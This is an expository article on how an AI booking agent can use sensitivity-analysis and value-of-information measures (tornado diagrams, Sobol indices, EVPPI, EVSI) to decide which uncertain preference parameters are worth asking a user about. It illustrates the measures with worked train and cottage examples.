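# Measuring how sensitive an AI agent's decisions are to uncertain reward parameters

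## Reward parameters, elicitation and two meanings of sensitivity

An AI agent that books a trip or plans household chores for someone has to rank its options by how good they are for that person. A common method is to list each option's features, such as price, duration and risk, multiply each feature by a weight that represents how much the person cares about it, and add up the results. The agent usually knows the features better than the weights, since a timetable gives the length of a journey but not the value a particular traveller puts on an hour. These weights, and any other uncertain numbers in the formula that scores outcomes (the agent's reward function), are called *reward parameters*, or preference parameters.

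An agent can learn about uncertain reward parameters through *preference elicitation*, which means asking questions, offering comparisons or observing choices. This takes the user's time and attention, so the agent needs a way to decide which parameters to ask about. One candidate is sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's results respond to changes in its inputs, which engineers and health economists have used for decades. But its methods measure different things, and some can lead the agent to ask the wrong question.

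### An agent that does not know the weights

Suppose an agent is booking a train. The fast train costs £90 and takes two hours, while the slow one costs £50 and takes four. Both arrive at the same central station. Let *w* be the value in pounds that the traveller puts on an hour saved, and *v* the value of arriving in the centre. The scores are then:

- fast train: *v* − 90 − 2*w*
- slow train: *v* − 50 − 4*w*

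The fast train is the better choice whenever *w* is above £20.

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) gives two reasons why weighted sums are so common: the software that searches large sets of combinations often cannot handle anything more complicated, and psychological research on decision making gives linear models some support. With a weighted sum, learning someone's preferences requires only estimating one weight per objective. However, Chajewska and Koller's *Utilities as Random Variables* (published in 2000, dated 2013 online) notes that researchers who looked for simple additive structure in databases of people's stated preferences rarely found it. Without that structure, the agent can assign a separate number to each complete outcome. These numbers are then the reward parameters, and there are usually many more of them than there are weights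 in a weighted sum.

The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how much the person wants it. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. When the agent is also unsure of the utilities themselves, it averages over those too. Suppose it thinks that *w* is equally likely to be £10 or £40. As Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out, expected utility is linear in the unknown utilities, so an agent that must act at once needs only their averages. Here the average is £25, the fast train scores *v* − 140 against *v* − 150, and the agent books the fast train. It would do the same if it knew for certain that *w* was £25. The spread of its belief has no effect on what it does now. It matters only for whether the agent should ask before acting. (Averaging over possible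 utility functions requires that they share a common scale, which Boutilier concedes is not a trivial assumption. Money provides one here.)

Many agents make a series of choices. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. One policy is to take the fast train but switch to the slow one if the fast one is running an hour late. The same arithmetic applies to policies, with expected total hours and expected total cost replacing the timetable figures.

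The agent's belief before it asks anything is its *prior*, and its belief after an answer is its *posterior*. Bayes' rule computes the posterior from the prior by raising the probability of the values that make the answer more likely. Suppose the agent asks whether the traveller would pay £25 to save an hour, and travellers answer in line with their true weight nine times out of ten. A "yes" raises the probability that *w* is £40 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the average of *w* from £25 to £37. A "no" lowers the average to £13, which makes the slow train the better choice.

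### Changing the value and changing the choice

The parameter *v* makes a large difference to how good the trip is. If *v* can be anywhere from £0 to £200, the fast train's score ranges from −£140 to £60, a swing of £200. Moving *w* from £10 to £40 changes the same score by only £60. On a tornado diagram, a bar chart of such swings with the longest bar on top, *v* would be at the top.

Yet asking about *v* would be a waste of the traveller's time. It raises both scores by the same amount, so it cancels when the agent compares them:

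score of fast − score of slow = 2*w* − 40

This holds for any weighted sum. The difference between two options' scores is the sum, over all features, of the weight times the difference in that feature, so a feature that both options have equally drops out however much the person cares about it. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) uses this cancellation in its questions, showing users only a few attributes at a time and instructing them to treat the omitted ones as identical.

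*Value sensitivity* is how much the worth of a plan changes when a parameter changes. *Decision sensitivity* is whether the best choice changes, and how much the user loses if the agent sticks with the old one. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024), in *The value of perfect information for the problem*, trace the distinction to the decision analysts James Felli and Gordon Hazen, who drew it in 1998 for medical decisions. In the train example, *v* has high value sensitivity but no decision sensitivity, while the weight *w* has both. If *w* is really £10, the fast train the agent chose leaves the traveller £20 worse off than the slow one would. If *w* is £40, the choice is right. Learning *w* before booking would therefore save £20 half the time, or £10 on average.

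A parameter can have a large effect on value without changing the decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between three possible sites for a nuclear waste repository in Switzerland. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some geological factors may greatly affect that probability without making another site preferable, while others with a smaller effect may be more likely to change the choice. Straub and colleagues argue that further investigation should focus on the factors that can change the choice.

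Decision sensitivity depends on the list of options. If we add a coach to the edge of the city, at £20 and four hours, *v* no longer cancels. With *w* at its average of £25, the coach scores −£120, so it beats the fast train whenever arriving in the centre is worth less than £20. Asking the traveller about *v* was useless before but might now be worth doing, even though the traveller's preferences haven't changed. No agent can draw up a permanent list of "important" preferences, because any new option can change which ones belong on it.

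It is also not enough to know that a parameter could change the choice. Choices change most easily when two options are nearly tied, which is when a mistake matters least. If the two trains were within 50 pence of each other, a mild liking for window seats could decide between them, but ignoring it would leave the traveller barely worse off. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) made this their main criticism of the measures then used in medicine. Those measures included the probability that the decision would change but left out the change in payoff, which was often small, so they could make a decision look much more sensitive than it was.

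### What questions cost

Health researchers have long asked people for utilities, often with discouraging results. The classic method, the standard gamble, asks a person to imagine living with some health condition and to say whether they would take a drug that cures it with a certain probability and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies the probability until the answer changes, then starts again with the next condition. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports that people need training before they can answer such questions, and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers.

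Chajewska and Koller report that in interviews about prenatal testing, researchers covered about ten outcomes an hour. A full description of that decision has 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones, so eliciting one woman's complete utility function would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers become much more frequent after the first few questions, as people tire.

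The problem remains with simpler questions, because the number needed grows quickly with the number of options. Comparing every pair among *n* options takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, which is 105 for 15 options (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*). For an assistant built on a language model, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, weigh the effort of reading a question and writing a reply against how much the user loses if the assistant takes the wrong action.

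One way to avoid eliciting weights is to use the same ones for everybody, as clinical practice has often done. Chajewska and colleagues give the example of recommending prenatal testing to all women over 35. They argue that such advice rarely suits all of them, because the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about the risk of miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised answers from language models, is based on a similar observation that two users can care about the same attributes of an answer but weight them differently.

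### Why an agent should rarely ask about everything

Boutilier gives two good reasons for an agent to ask only a few questions about preferences. Some preferences have no bearing on the decision at hand, for instance because the outcomes they concern cannot occur. Learning others would improve the decision only slightly, and the agent can safely skip a question if the improvement doesn't justify the burden of asking.

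Both parts apply to ordinary choices. Someone choosing among 15 flats may have ruled out ten at a glance, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek note that comparing clearly inferior options has little value when the aim is only to find the best one. If the two best flats are almost equally good, finding out which is better may take many questions, although the person would lose little by taking either.

The same reasoning gives the agent a rule for when to stop asking questions. In *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for communication between agents and people, the agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision on average and subtracts a penalty for asking. The difference is the *net value of a question*. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer cannot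 have positive information value if it changes neither the agent's belief, nor what the user has authorised it to do, nor the value of any later action. An answer can give permission as well as report a preference, so "May I spend more than £80?" can be worth asking even if the agent is fairly sure what the traveller would like.

The rule can fail when questions are useful only in combination. Boutilier constructs a case in which no single answer could change the decision but a series of answers could, so an agent that values one question at a time asks none of them. The rule also counts only the present decision, whereas a weight that is irrelevant to today's booking may matter next week. That would favour asking more now and storing the answers, if they stay accurate. *PrefDisco* gives some reason to doubt that they will, since it treats preferences as specific to each task. The same person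 may want different kinds of answer to a medical question in different contexts.

### Where the ideas came from

Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano trace the idea of valuing information from a 1926 note by Frank Ramsey, through Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who in 1961 defined the expected value of perfect information as the value of knowing the truth before choosing. In 1966 Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" described the same quantity as the value of "clairvoyance". In a standard example, a landowner must drill for oil or sell without knowing whether there is any oil. The landowner is unsure about the ground but certain of the payoffs. This was the usual assumption; as Chajewska and Koller observe, traditional decision theory ignored uncertainty about utilities. A few researchers departed from it in the early 1990s,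 including Holly Jimison and colleagues, who suggested explicitly representing uncertainty about a patient's key utilities. A fuller change came around 2000, when Chajewska, Koller and Parr treated a user's utilities as random quantities, with a prior that could come from a database of other people's answers, and used Howard's measure to choose the next question. In 2002 Boutilier followed with a method for planning a whole series of questions.

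### Why the evidence comes in several kinds

These measures help an agent choose its questions only if several conditions hold. The measures must pick out the right parameters in principle. In decisions that people really face, they must lead to different questions than simpler methods would, or the extra work is pointless. A computer must be able to estimate them well enough and fast enough. And people must answer roughly as the calculations assume.

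A mathematical proof can settle the first of these, within limits. It covers every case that meets its assumptions, not just one case as a worked example such as the two trains does. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove, for a particular model of the errors in people's judgments, that the best single way to make an estimate of the difference between two options more precise is to compare those two directly. They say explicitly that this does not settle which difference the agent should try to estimate more precisely. No proof can establish whether real errors follow the model.

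Researchers test the second claim by applying several measures to a decision model built for practical use. *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) did this with a published model of treatments for a throat cancer, and the parameter with the highest information value was one that the model's developers had not judged sensitive. This is good evidence that the choice of measure matters outside textbook cases. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because most inputs to such models are survival rates and risks, though this one also had weights for quality of life after surgery and after radiation.

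Simulations test an agent on artificial users. The experimenter knows each user's true weights, so can calculate exactly how much worse a poor choice was than the best one, which is almost impossible with a real person. But artificial users answer as their designers programmed them to, so an agent that shares the designers' assumptions will look better than it should. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who use a language model to play the users, try to reduce this advantage by giving the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produces the answers. Chajewska and colleagues instead tested their method on utility functions that researchers had elicited from 51 pregnant women. The preferences were real, but none of the women took the method's shortened interview.

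Only studies with people can show how long the questions take, when fatigue sets in and how often answers contradict each other. They can also cast doubt on the assumption, which underlies the other kinds of evidence, that a fixed weight exists. Chajewska and colleagues cite research on the standard gamble in which the elicited utilities depended on the order in which the interviewer went through the probabilities.

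## Seven measures of sensitivity applied to one decision

Engineers, health economists and decision analysts have developed several measures that an agent could use to choose its questions. These measures can disagree even about a small decision. Suppose an agent is booking a train journey and finds three options:

| Option | Price | Hours | Changes of train |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €60 | 5 | 1 |
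| Y | €105 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | €90 | 5 | 0 |

The agent is unsure of three independent reward parameters. The value of making the trip, *T*, is either €200 or €600, and the agent thinks both equally likely. The cost to the traveller of an hour on the train, *h*, is either €10 or €30, again with equal probability. The cost of having to change trains, *r*, is €0 with probability 0.92, because most travellers don't mind. For the rest, who may have heavy luggage or a bad knee, it is €200.

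The options are worth:

- X: *T* − 60 − 5*h* − *r*
- Y: *T* − 105 − 3*h* − *r*
- Z: *T* − 90 − 5*h*

On average, *T* is €400, *h* is €20 and *r* is €16. That makes X worth €224, Y €219 and Z €210, so an agent that has to book without asking picks X.

In the formulas below, *V*(*a*) is the worth of option *a*, and E[*V*(*a*)] is its average over everything the agent doesn't know. E[*V*(*a*) | *p*] is the average once the agent knows the parameter *p*.

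### How much the worth of the trip varies

The textbook recipe for a tornado diagram is in McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*. The analyst first sets every parameter to a base value. Each parameter then moves, on its own, to a low value that it has a 10% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The length of its bar is the resulting swing in the worth of the option:

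width(*p*) = | *V*(X) at high *p* − *V*(X) at low *p* |

For option X, the bar for *T* is €400 long. The bar for *h* is €100 long, since the journey takes five hours and *h* varies by €20. The bar for *r* has no length because 92% of the probability is on €0, which puts the 10th and 90th percentiles both at €0. The diagram therefore leaves out the travellers who hate changing trains.

The diagram depends on the range chosen for each parameter. If the analyst uses the lowest and highest possible values instead, the bar for *r* is €200 long and moves up to second place. *Tornado charts*, from the manual for the modelling program Analytica, also describes varying every input by the same percentage. Moving each parameter 10% either side of its average gives bars of €80 for *T*, €20 for *h* and €3.20 for *r*. So *T* always has the longest bar, but the bar for *r* ranges from invisible to half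 as long as the one for *T*.

The *Sobol index* avoids the choice of range by using the whole probability distribution. It is the share of a result's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that is due to one parameter:

Sobol index(*p*) = Var( E[*V*(X) | *p*] ) / Var( *V*(X) )

The numerator is the variance in the average worth of X as *p* varies. It is 200² = 40,000 for *T*, 5² × 10² = 2,500 for *h*, and 200² × 0.08 × 0.92 = 2,944 for *r*. The total is 45,444, so the shares are about 88% for *T*, 5.5% for *h* and 6.5% for *r*.

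Strictly, this is the first-order index; the total index also includes the effects a parameter has in combination with others. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states that the two are equal if and only if the parameter's contribution is simply added to the rest, as it is here. They would differ if the agent were also unsure how long the traveller would wait at the change, because the cost of the wait would be its length multiplied by *h*.

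McNamee and Celona's shortcut estimates each parameter's share of the variance by squaring its swing and dividing by the sum of the squared swings. With the percentile bars, this gives *T* 94%, *h* 6% and *r* 0%. With the full-range bars, *r* gets 19%, about three times its true share. The shortcut assumes that a parameter's swing is proportional to its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), which is a poor assumption for *r* because it is nearly always zero.

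An agent using any of these would ask about *T* first. The answer wouldn't help it choose a train, because *T* cancels out of every comparison. Similarly, McNamee and Celona say that the largest uncertainties in business decisions often raise or lower the value of all the alternatives by about the same amount. These uncertainties are usually macroeconomic. McNamee and Celona suggest combining such variables into one or two branching points of the decision tree, where each branch is a scenario that sets several variables at once. This leaves room in the tree for the uncertainties that distinguish between alternatives.

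Conversely, a parameter that has no effect on the preferred option may still be the one most worth learning. Straub and colleagues compare three systems for protecting against a load such as a flood, costing €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The €15 million system is best on average, but the strength of the cheapest system is the most valuable thing to learn, because the buyer can save money by switching to it if it is strong enough. That strength does not affect the losses under the €15 million system, so it would have no bar on a tornado diagram for that system.

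### How close the choice is to changing

Threshold analysis starts from the choice instead. The analyst raises or lowers one parameter, keeping the others at their averages, until a different option becomes the best. In the booking example it is easiest to use the differences between the options:

- X − Y = 45 − 2*h*
- X − Z = 30 − *r*

X falls behind Y when *h* goes above €22.50, and behind Z when *r* goes above €30. No value of *T* makes any difference. The measure is the distance from the average to the threshold:

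distance(*p*) = (threshold of *p* − average of *p*) / average of *p*

The distance to the break-even point is 12.5% for *h* and 87.5% for *r*. A small distance means high sensitivity, so an agent using this measure would ask about *h*. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends pairing the tornado diagram with a spiderplot, which has room for fewer variables but shows how much each must change to reach the break-even point.

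Threshold distances depend on the units. As a percentage of the average, *r* is seven times as far from its threshold as *h*. In standard deviations the distances are nearly equal, at 0.26 for *r* and 0.25 for *h*. Felli and Hazen list the difficulty of defining such distances among the limitations of traditional sensitivity analysis. The distance also doesn't show how likely the parameter is to cross the threshold. In this example *r* is never near its threshold of €30. It is either €0, where X is safe, or €200, where X is a bad mistake.

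The *probability of decision change* takes account of this. It is the chance that learning a parameter's true value would change the best choice:

P( best option given *p* ≠ X )

If the agent learned that *h* was €30, X would be worth €174 on average, Y €189 and Z €160, so it would switch to Y. If it learned that *h* was €10, it would keep X. The probability of change for *h* is therefore 0.5. If the agent learned that *r* was €200, X would fall to €40 and Y to €35, but Z would be worth €210, so it would switch to Z. That happens with probability 0.08. For *T* the probability of change is zero.

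In larger problems, analysts estimate such figures by *probabilistic sensitivity analysis* (PSA). They draw all the uncertain parameters from their distributions thousands of times and record the results and the best option each time. The booking example is small enough to work out exactly. X is the best option in 46% of cases, Y in another 46% and Z in 8%. The agent's choice, X, is therefore wrong in 54% of cases. In most of those, Y would have been only €15 better, so the frequency of wrong choices overstates the need to ask questions.

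### How much the agent would learn

Another approach is to ask about whatever the agent is most unsure of. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a parameter whose possible values *v* have probabilities P(*v*), it is:

H(*p*) = − sum over *v* of P(*v*) log₂ P(*v*)

*Information gain* is the expected fall in entropy. Learning a parameter exactly removes all its entropy, so the gain is 1 bit each for *T* and *h*, and 0.40 bits for *r*. The gain is smaller for *r* because the agent is already fairly confident that the traveller doesn't mind changing trains.

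The formula doesn't include euro amounts, so *T* would still have an entropy of one bit if its two possible values were €399 and €401. An agent that went by information gain would be indifferent between asking about *T* and *h*, and would leave *r* until last. *Value of Information* makes a similar criticism of earlier methods for deciding when an agent should ask, because they ignore how the worth of information depends on the stakes of the task and the importance of each feature.

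### What the agent would gain by knowing

The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the average improvement in the result if the agent learns one parameter exactly before choosing:

EVPPI(*p*) = E[ max E[*V*(*a*) | *p*] ] − max E[*V*(*a*)]

In both terms, "max" means the highest value among the options *a*. The first term is the value the agent expects if it learns *p* and then chooses the best option, averaged over the possible values of *p*. The second is the value it expects if it chooses now, which is €224.

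If the agent learned *h*, it would keep X, worth €274, when *h* was €10 and take Y, worth €189, when *h* was €30. The average is €231.50, so the EVPPI is €7.50. If it learned *r*, it would keep X, worth €240, with probability 0.92 and take Z, worth €210, with probability 0.08. The average is €237.60, so the EVPPI is €13.60. If it learned *T*, it would keep X either way, worth €24 or €424. The average is €224 again, so the EVPPI is zero.

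Felli and Hazen point out that the EVPPI is also the probability of a decision change multiplied by the average gain when the decision does change. This makes it easy to see why *r* comes out ahead:

- for *h*: 0.5 × €15 = €7.50
- for *r*: 0.08 × €170 = €13.60

The calculation treats an 8% chance of saving €170 as equivalent to a certain €13.60. MUCM's *Discussion*, part of a toolkit for analysing computer simulations, states that such a calculation requires a scale of losses on which a certain loss of 1 is as bad as a coin toss between losing 0 and losing 2. If a traveller would find a miserable journey worse than its average cost suggests, the €200 should be larger, and asking about *r* would be worth even more.

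The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the gain from learning everything at once:

EVPI = E[ max *V*(*a*) ] − max E[*V*(*a*)]

As *T* makes no difference to the choice, there are only four cases to consider:

| *h* | *r* | Probability | Best option | Gain over X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0 | 0.46 | X | €0 |
| €30 | €0 | 0.46 | Y | €15 |
| €10 | €200 | 0.04 | Z | €170 |
| €30 | €200 | 0.04 | Z | €170 |

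The average gain is €20.50, while the EVPPIs for the single parameters add up to €21.10. The difference of €0.60 comes from the bottom row of the table. In that case, an agent that knew only *h* would gain €15 by switching to Y, and an agent that knew only *r* would gain €170 by switching to Z. An agent that knew both could book only one train, so it would gain €170, not €185. The case has a probability of 0.04, so the €15 difference contributes 0.04 × €15 = €0.60 to the average.

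The sum can also be too small. In the example of the three protection systems, the values Straub and colleagues give for the individual parameters add up to €878,000, but learning all the parameters together is worth €920,000. An agent therefore can't find the value of asking two questions by adding their separate values.

Those figures leave out uncertainty about the largest load the system will ever face. Knowing that load in advance would be worth €1.88 million, more than everything else combined, but nobody can know it. Including it would raise the EVPI from €0.92 million to €2.3 million. Straub and colleagues recommend the lower figure, which counts only what an investigation could find out. For a booking agent, the equivalent might be whether the train will be late. The traveller can't answer that, so the agent should average over possible delays before calculating the value of a question.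 According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), Suri and colleagues apply the EVPI to the settings that agents must fill in for software tools, and make a related distinction between uncertainty about what the user has specified and uncertainty in the model's own predictions.

### When the answer may be wrong

Perfect information is rarely available from a person. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the expected gain from an imperfect source, such as one answer:

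EVSI = E[ max E[*V*(*a*) | answer] ] − max E[*V*(*a*)]

Suppose the agent can ask the traveller one yes/no question about each parameter, and the traveller answers correctly nine times out of ten, whichever answer is true. A question about *T* still has no value.

The agent could learn about *h* by asking whether the traveller would pay €20 to save an hour. After a "yes", it would believe with probability 0.9 that *h* is €30, which makes the average value of *h* €28. Y would then be better than X by 2 × 28 − 45, or €11. After a "no", the agent would keep X. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the EVSI is €5.50.

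The question about *r* could be whether the traveller would pay €100 to avoid a change. The probability that the traveller minds changing and correctly says "yes" is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, and the probability that they don't mind and wrongly say "yes" is 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.092. A "yes" therefore has a probability of 0.164, and there is only a 44% chance that it is true. It is still enough to act on, because it raises the average of *r* to about €87.80, which makes Z better than X by €57.80. Multiplying this gain by 0.164 gives an EVSI of €9.48.

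The answer to the question about *h* provides 0.53 bits of information and the answer about *r* provides 0.17, both less than perfect knowledge would. The question about *h* therefore yields about three times as much information as the one about *r*, but is worth little more than half as much in euros.

Suppose each question costs the traveller €6 worth of time and annoyance. Subtracting that cost leaves a net value of €3.48 for the question about changes and −€0.50 for the question about hours, so the agent should ask only about changes. Health economists make the same subtraction when deciding whether to pay for a clinical study. ISPOR's *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, a health economics task force report, covers four measures: EVPI, EVPPI, EVSI and the expected net benefit of sampling, which is the EVSI minus the cost of the research.

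A perfect answer about *h* would be worth €7.50, so an agent that trusted every answer would ask that question too. The question costs €6, so it is worth asking only if the traveller's answers are correct more than 92.5% of the time. Accuracy can also change which question is worth more. If answers were correct only 70% of the time, the question about *h* would be worth €1.50 and the one about *r* €1.24, because so few travellers mind changing that 83% of the "yes" answers would be false. At 60%, neither answer could change the booking, so both questions would be worth nothing, although their information gain would still be positive.

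The cost of asking matters just as much. At €5 a question, the agent would first ask about changes. After a "yes" it would book Z without asking more, since nothing it could learn about *h* would make X or Y better than Z. After a "no" it would then ask about *h*, for a net gain of 50 cents. The cost may depend on things unrelated to the trip. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers several tasks that share one human, where a question about one task uses up attention that another may need. The agent can sometimes search for the missing information itself, or keep working while it waits for a reply.

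### Why the rankings differ

Here are all the results together:

| Measure | *T* | *h* | *r* | Ask first about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado width for X, 10th to 90th percentile | €400 | €100 | €0 | *T* |
| Tornado width for X, full range | €400 | €100 | €200 | *T* |
| Rise from the average at which X loses | never | 12.5% | 87.5% | *h* |
| Probability of decision change | 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | *h* |
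| Sobol index for X | 88% | 5.5% | 6.5% | *T* |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.40 bits | *T* or *h* |
| EVPPI | €0 | €7.50 | €13.60 | *r* |
| EVSI, answers 90% correct | €0 | €5.50 | €9.48 | *r* |

These numbers are all correct. They differ because each measure suits a different task, and for some of the measures we can identify that task exactly.

The Sobol index measures how useful it would be to learn a parameter if the agent had already booked X and had to tell the traveller how much the trip would be worth, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. The agent's best estimate would be the average, €224, and its expected penalty would be the variance, 45,444. Learning *T* first would cut the expected penalty by 40,000, or 88%. So in this task the Sobol index equals the EVPPI divided by the EVPI, as Straub and colleagues note for any decision with a squared penalty of this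 kind. *T* would be the best parameter to ask about if the agent had to predict the trip's value rather than choose the train.

Information gain has a similar interpretation. Suppose the agent has to state a probability for each possible value of *h*, and its score is the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the true one. Now it would give each value 0.5 and score −1. If it knew *h*, it would give the true value 1 and score 0. The improvement is 1, the same as the entropy in bits. *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that measures of variance reduction give the value of information to a forecaster under a quadratic score, and that an entropy-type measure does the same under a logarithmic one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also derive information gain as a special case of their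 rule for deciding when an assistant should ask, under conditions that include zero costs and actions that reveal nothing. Information gain is therefore a sensible measure for an agent meant to build an accurate profile of the traveller, but less suitable for one meant to book the right train today.

Changing the task can reverse the ranking of uncertain parameters even when there are no options to choose between. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of an analyst forecasting the time until a critical event, which depends on two uncertain rates. If the analyst reports only the average time, information about the second rate is worth 19% more than information about the first. If the analyst reports the whole probability distribution and the forecast is graded with a standard score, information about the second rate is worth 11.5% less than information about the first.

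Threshold distance and the probability of decision change do concern the right decision, but each leaves out part of the calculation. The distance to a threshold includes neither the chance of crossing it nor the cost of being on the wrong side. The probability of change includes the chance but not the cost, so it gives the same weight to the €15 at stake with *h* as to the €170 at stake with *r*. Felli and Hazen argue that the question should be "How likely and with what effect?" The protection systems are a less extreme case than the booking. Two of the parameters there have almost the same probability of changing the decision, 0.37 and 0.36, but learning the one with the lower probability is worth 37% more.

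The measures won't always disagree this much. When Straub and colleagues change their example so that the engineer can choose a system of any strength, instead of one of three, the Sobol indices rank the parameters in the same order as the EVPPI. With a continuous choice, almost any new information leads the agent to adjust its plan, while with a few fixed options, much of what it might learn leads to no change.

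The simpler measures have the advantage of needing less information. For a tornado diagram, the analyst has to supply only a range for each parameter. The EVPPI requires a probability distribution, a list of options and a way of scoring them, and Borgonovo and colleagues suggest that analysts may use tornado diagrams because they lack these. A booking agent already has the options and the scoring formula, but the probabilities are a more serious problem. If 4% of travellers mind changing, rather than 8%, the EVPPI of *r* is €6.80 and *h* becomes the better parameter to ask about. The agent would need reasonably good data about a small minority of travellers to rank the parameters correctly.

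### A tornado diagram of the difference

Part of the problem with the tornado diagram can easily be fixed by making the bars show the difference in value between two options instead of the value of one. Johnson and Tani's *Perform Probabilistic Analysis and Identify Insights*, a chapter of a decision analysis handbook, treats "direct" and "delta" tornado diagrams as separate tools. Software can draw delta diagrams automatically. *Tornado diagrams outputs*, from TreeAge's manual for its decision-modelling software, describes a version that also marks the parameter value at which the difference changes sign and another option becomes the best.

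With the full range of values, the bars for the booking example are:

| Difference | *T* | *h* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X − Y | no bar | €25 to −€15 | no bar |
| X − Z | no bar | no bar | €30 to −€170 |

The bar for *T* is gone, and the two remaining bars cross zero, so either *h* or *r* could change the choice. The part of each bar below zero shows how much the traveller would lose if the agent stuck with X, which is €15 if *h* is high and €170 if *r* is high.

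The agent needs a diagram for each rival. If it compared X only with the runner-up, Y, it would miss the effect of *r*, because both journeys involve one change. The range matters as much as before, since *r* has no bar in either diagram when the 10th and 90th percentiles are used. Each bar shows the effect of varying one parameter alone, so the diagrams can miss a change of choice that happens only when two parameters vary together. McNamee and Celona partly deal with this by giving a single bar to parameters that tend to rise and fall together, such as the growth rates of costs for several similar products.

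A difference diagram also contains no probabilities. If only 3% of travellers minded changing trains, the bar for *r* would stay the same length, but the EVPPI of *r* would fall to €5.10, below the €7.50 for *h*. Each parameter in this example has only two possible values, so multiplying the part of the bar below zero by the probability that the difference is negative gives the same EVPPIs as before, 0.5 × €15 for *h* and 0.08 × €170 for *r*. For more complicated cases, *Javelin Diagrams* proposes adding the probability of decision change and the information value to the tornado diagram, and tests this on a medical decision with seven parameters.

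## What is proved about the value of information, and what it assumes

Some of the results for the train booking hold for every decision, while others depend on the numbers in that example. A smaller example shows which are which. Suppose an agent is booking a holiday cottage for a family and must choose between a plain one and one with a sea view and a garden that costs €45 more. Let *s* be what the sea view is worth to the family and *g* what the garden is worth. The agent thinks each is independently €0 or €40, with equal probability. After the extra cost, the second cottage is worth *s* + *g* − 45 more than the plain one. This averages −€5, so an agent that doesn't ask the family books the plain one.

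### Why free information cannot hurt on average

Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to *s* being €40. The garden is worth €20 on average, so the better cottage is worth 40*q* − 25 and the best choice is worth:

max(0, 40*q* − 25)

On a graph, this line is flat until *q* reaches 0.625 and then rises. Currently *q* is 0.5 and the value is €0. If the agent learns *s*, *q* moves either to 0, where the value is €0, or to 1, where it is €15. The average of those two values is €7.50, which is the EVPPI of the sea view.

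The general proof has the same shape. The average worth of any one option is a straight line when plotted against a probability, and the highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards. Mathematicians call such a function convex. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs an agent might hold after an answer always average out to the belief it holds now. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function over several points is at least as high as its value at the average point, so:

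E[ *V*(posterior) ] ≥ *V*(prior)

Here *V* is the value of the best choice under a given belief. The value of information is the left side minus the right, as *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines it for decisions in general, so it can't be negative. The same conclusion follows without mathematics, because an agent that receives an answer can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

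The value can still be zero. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that information has value if and only if it has some chance of moving the agent's belief out of the confidence set, which is the set of beliefs under which every choice that is optimal now would remain optimal. In the cottage example, this set contains every *q* up to 0.625, so an answer about the sea view is worthless unless the family answers correctly more than 62.5% of the time. If the agent can instead adjust its choice smoothly, there is no such cut-off. The value then grows roughly with the square of the distance the belief moves, so halving the distance reduces the value to about a quarter.

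The guarantee holds only on average. A quarter of the time, the family values the view at €40 and the garden at nothing. In that case, an agent that learns only about the view books the better cottage and leaves the family €5 worse off.

If the same answer is useful for two separate decisions whose payoffs add up, its total value is always the sum of its values for each decision. For example, if an answer about sea views is worth €7.50 for this summer's booking and €4 for next summer's, it is worth €11.50 in total, provided that the family's tastes don't change.

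### Upper limits on the value of an answer

Suppose the family's answer to a question depends on *s* and on random slips, but tells the agent nothing else about *g*. An agent that already knew *s* could imitate the answer by rolling dice with the right odds. The real answer therefore can't be worth more to the agent than knowing *s*:

EVSI(answer about *s*) ≤ EVPPI(*s*)

Straub and colleagues illustrate this with their choice between three protection systems. One of the unknowns is *M*, which sets the typical size of the largest load. An engineer can learn about *M* by measuring past loads. As the number of measurements grows, their value rises towards €336,000, the EVPPI of *M*.

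If a parameter's EVPPI is lower than the cost of asking, the agent can rule out every question about that parameter alone, however well worded, without estimating how accurately people would answer.

Felli and Hazen's formula for the EVPPI also has a short proof. If learning the parameter leaves the choice as it was, the gain is zero, so only the cases with a change contribute to the average:

EVPPI(*p*) = P(choice changes) × E[ gain | choice changes ]

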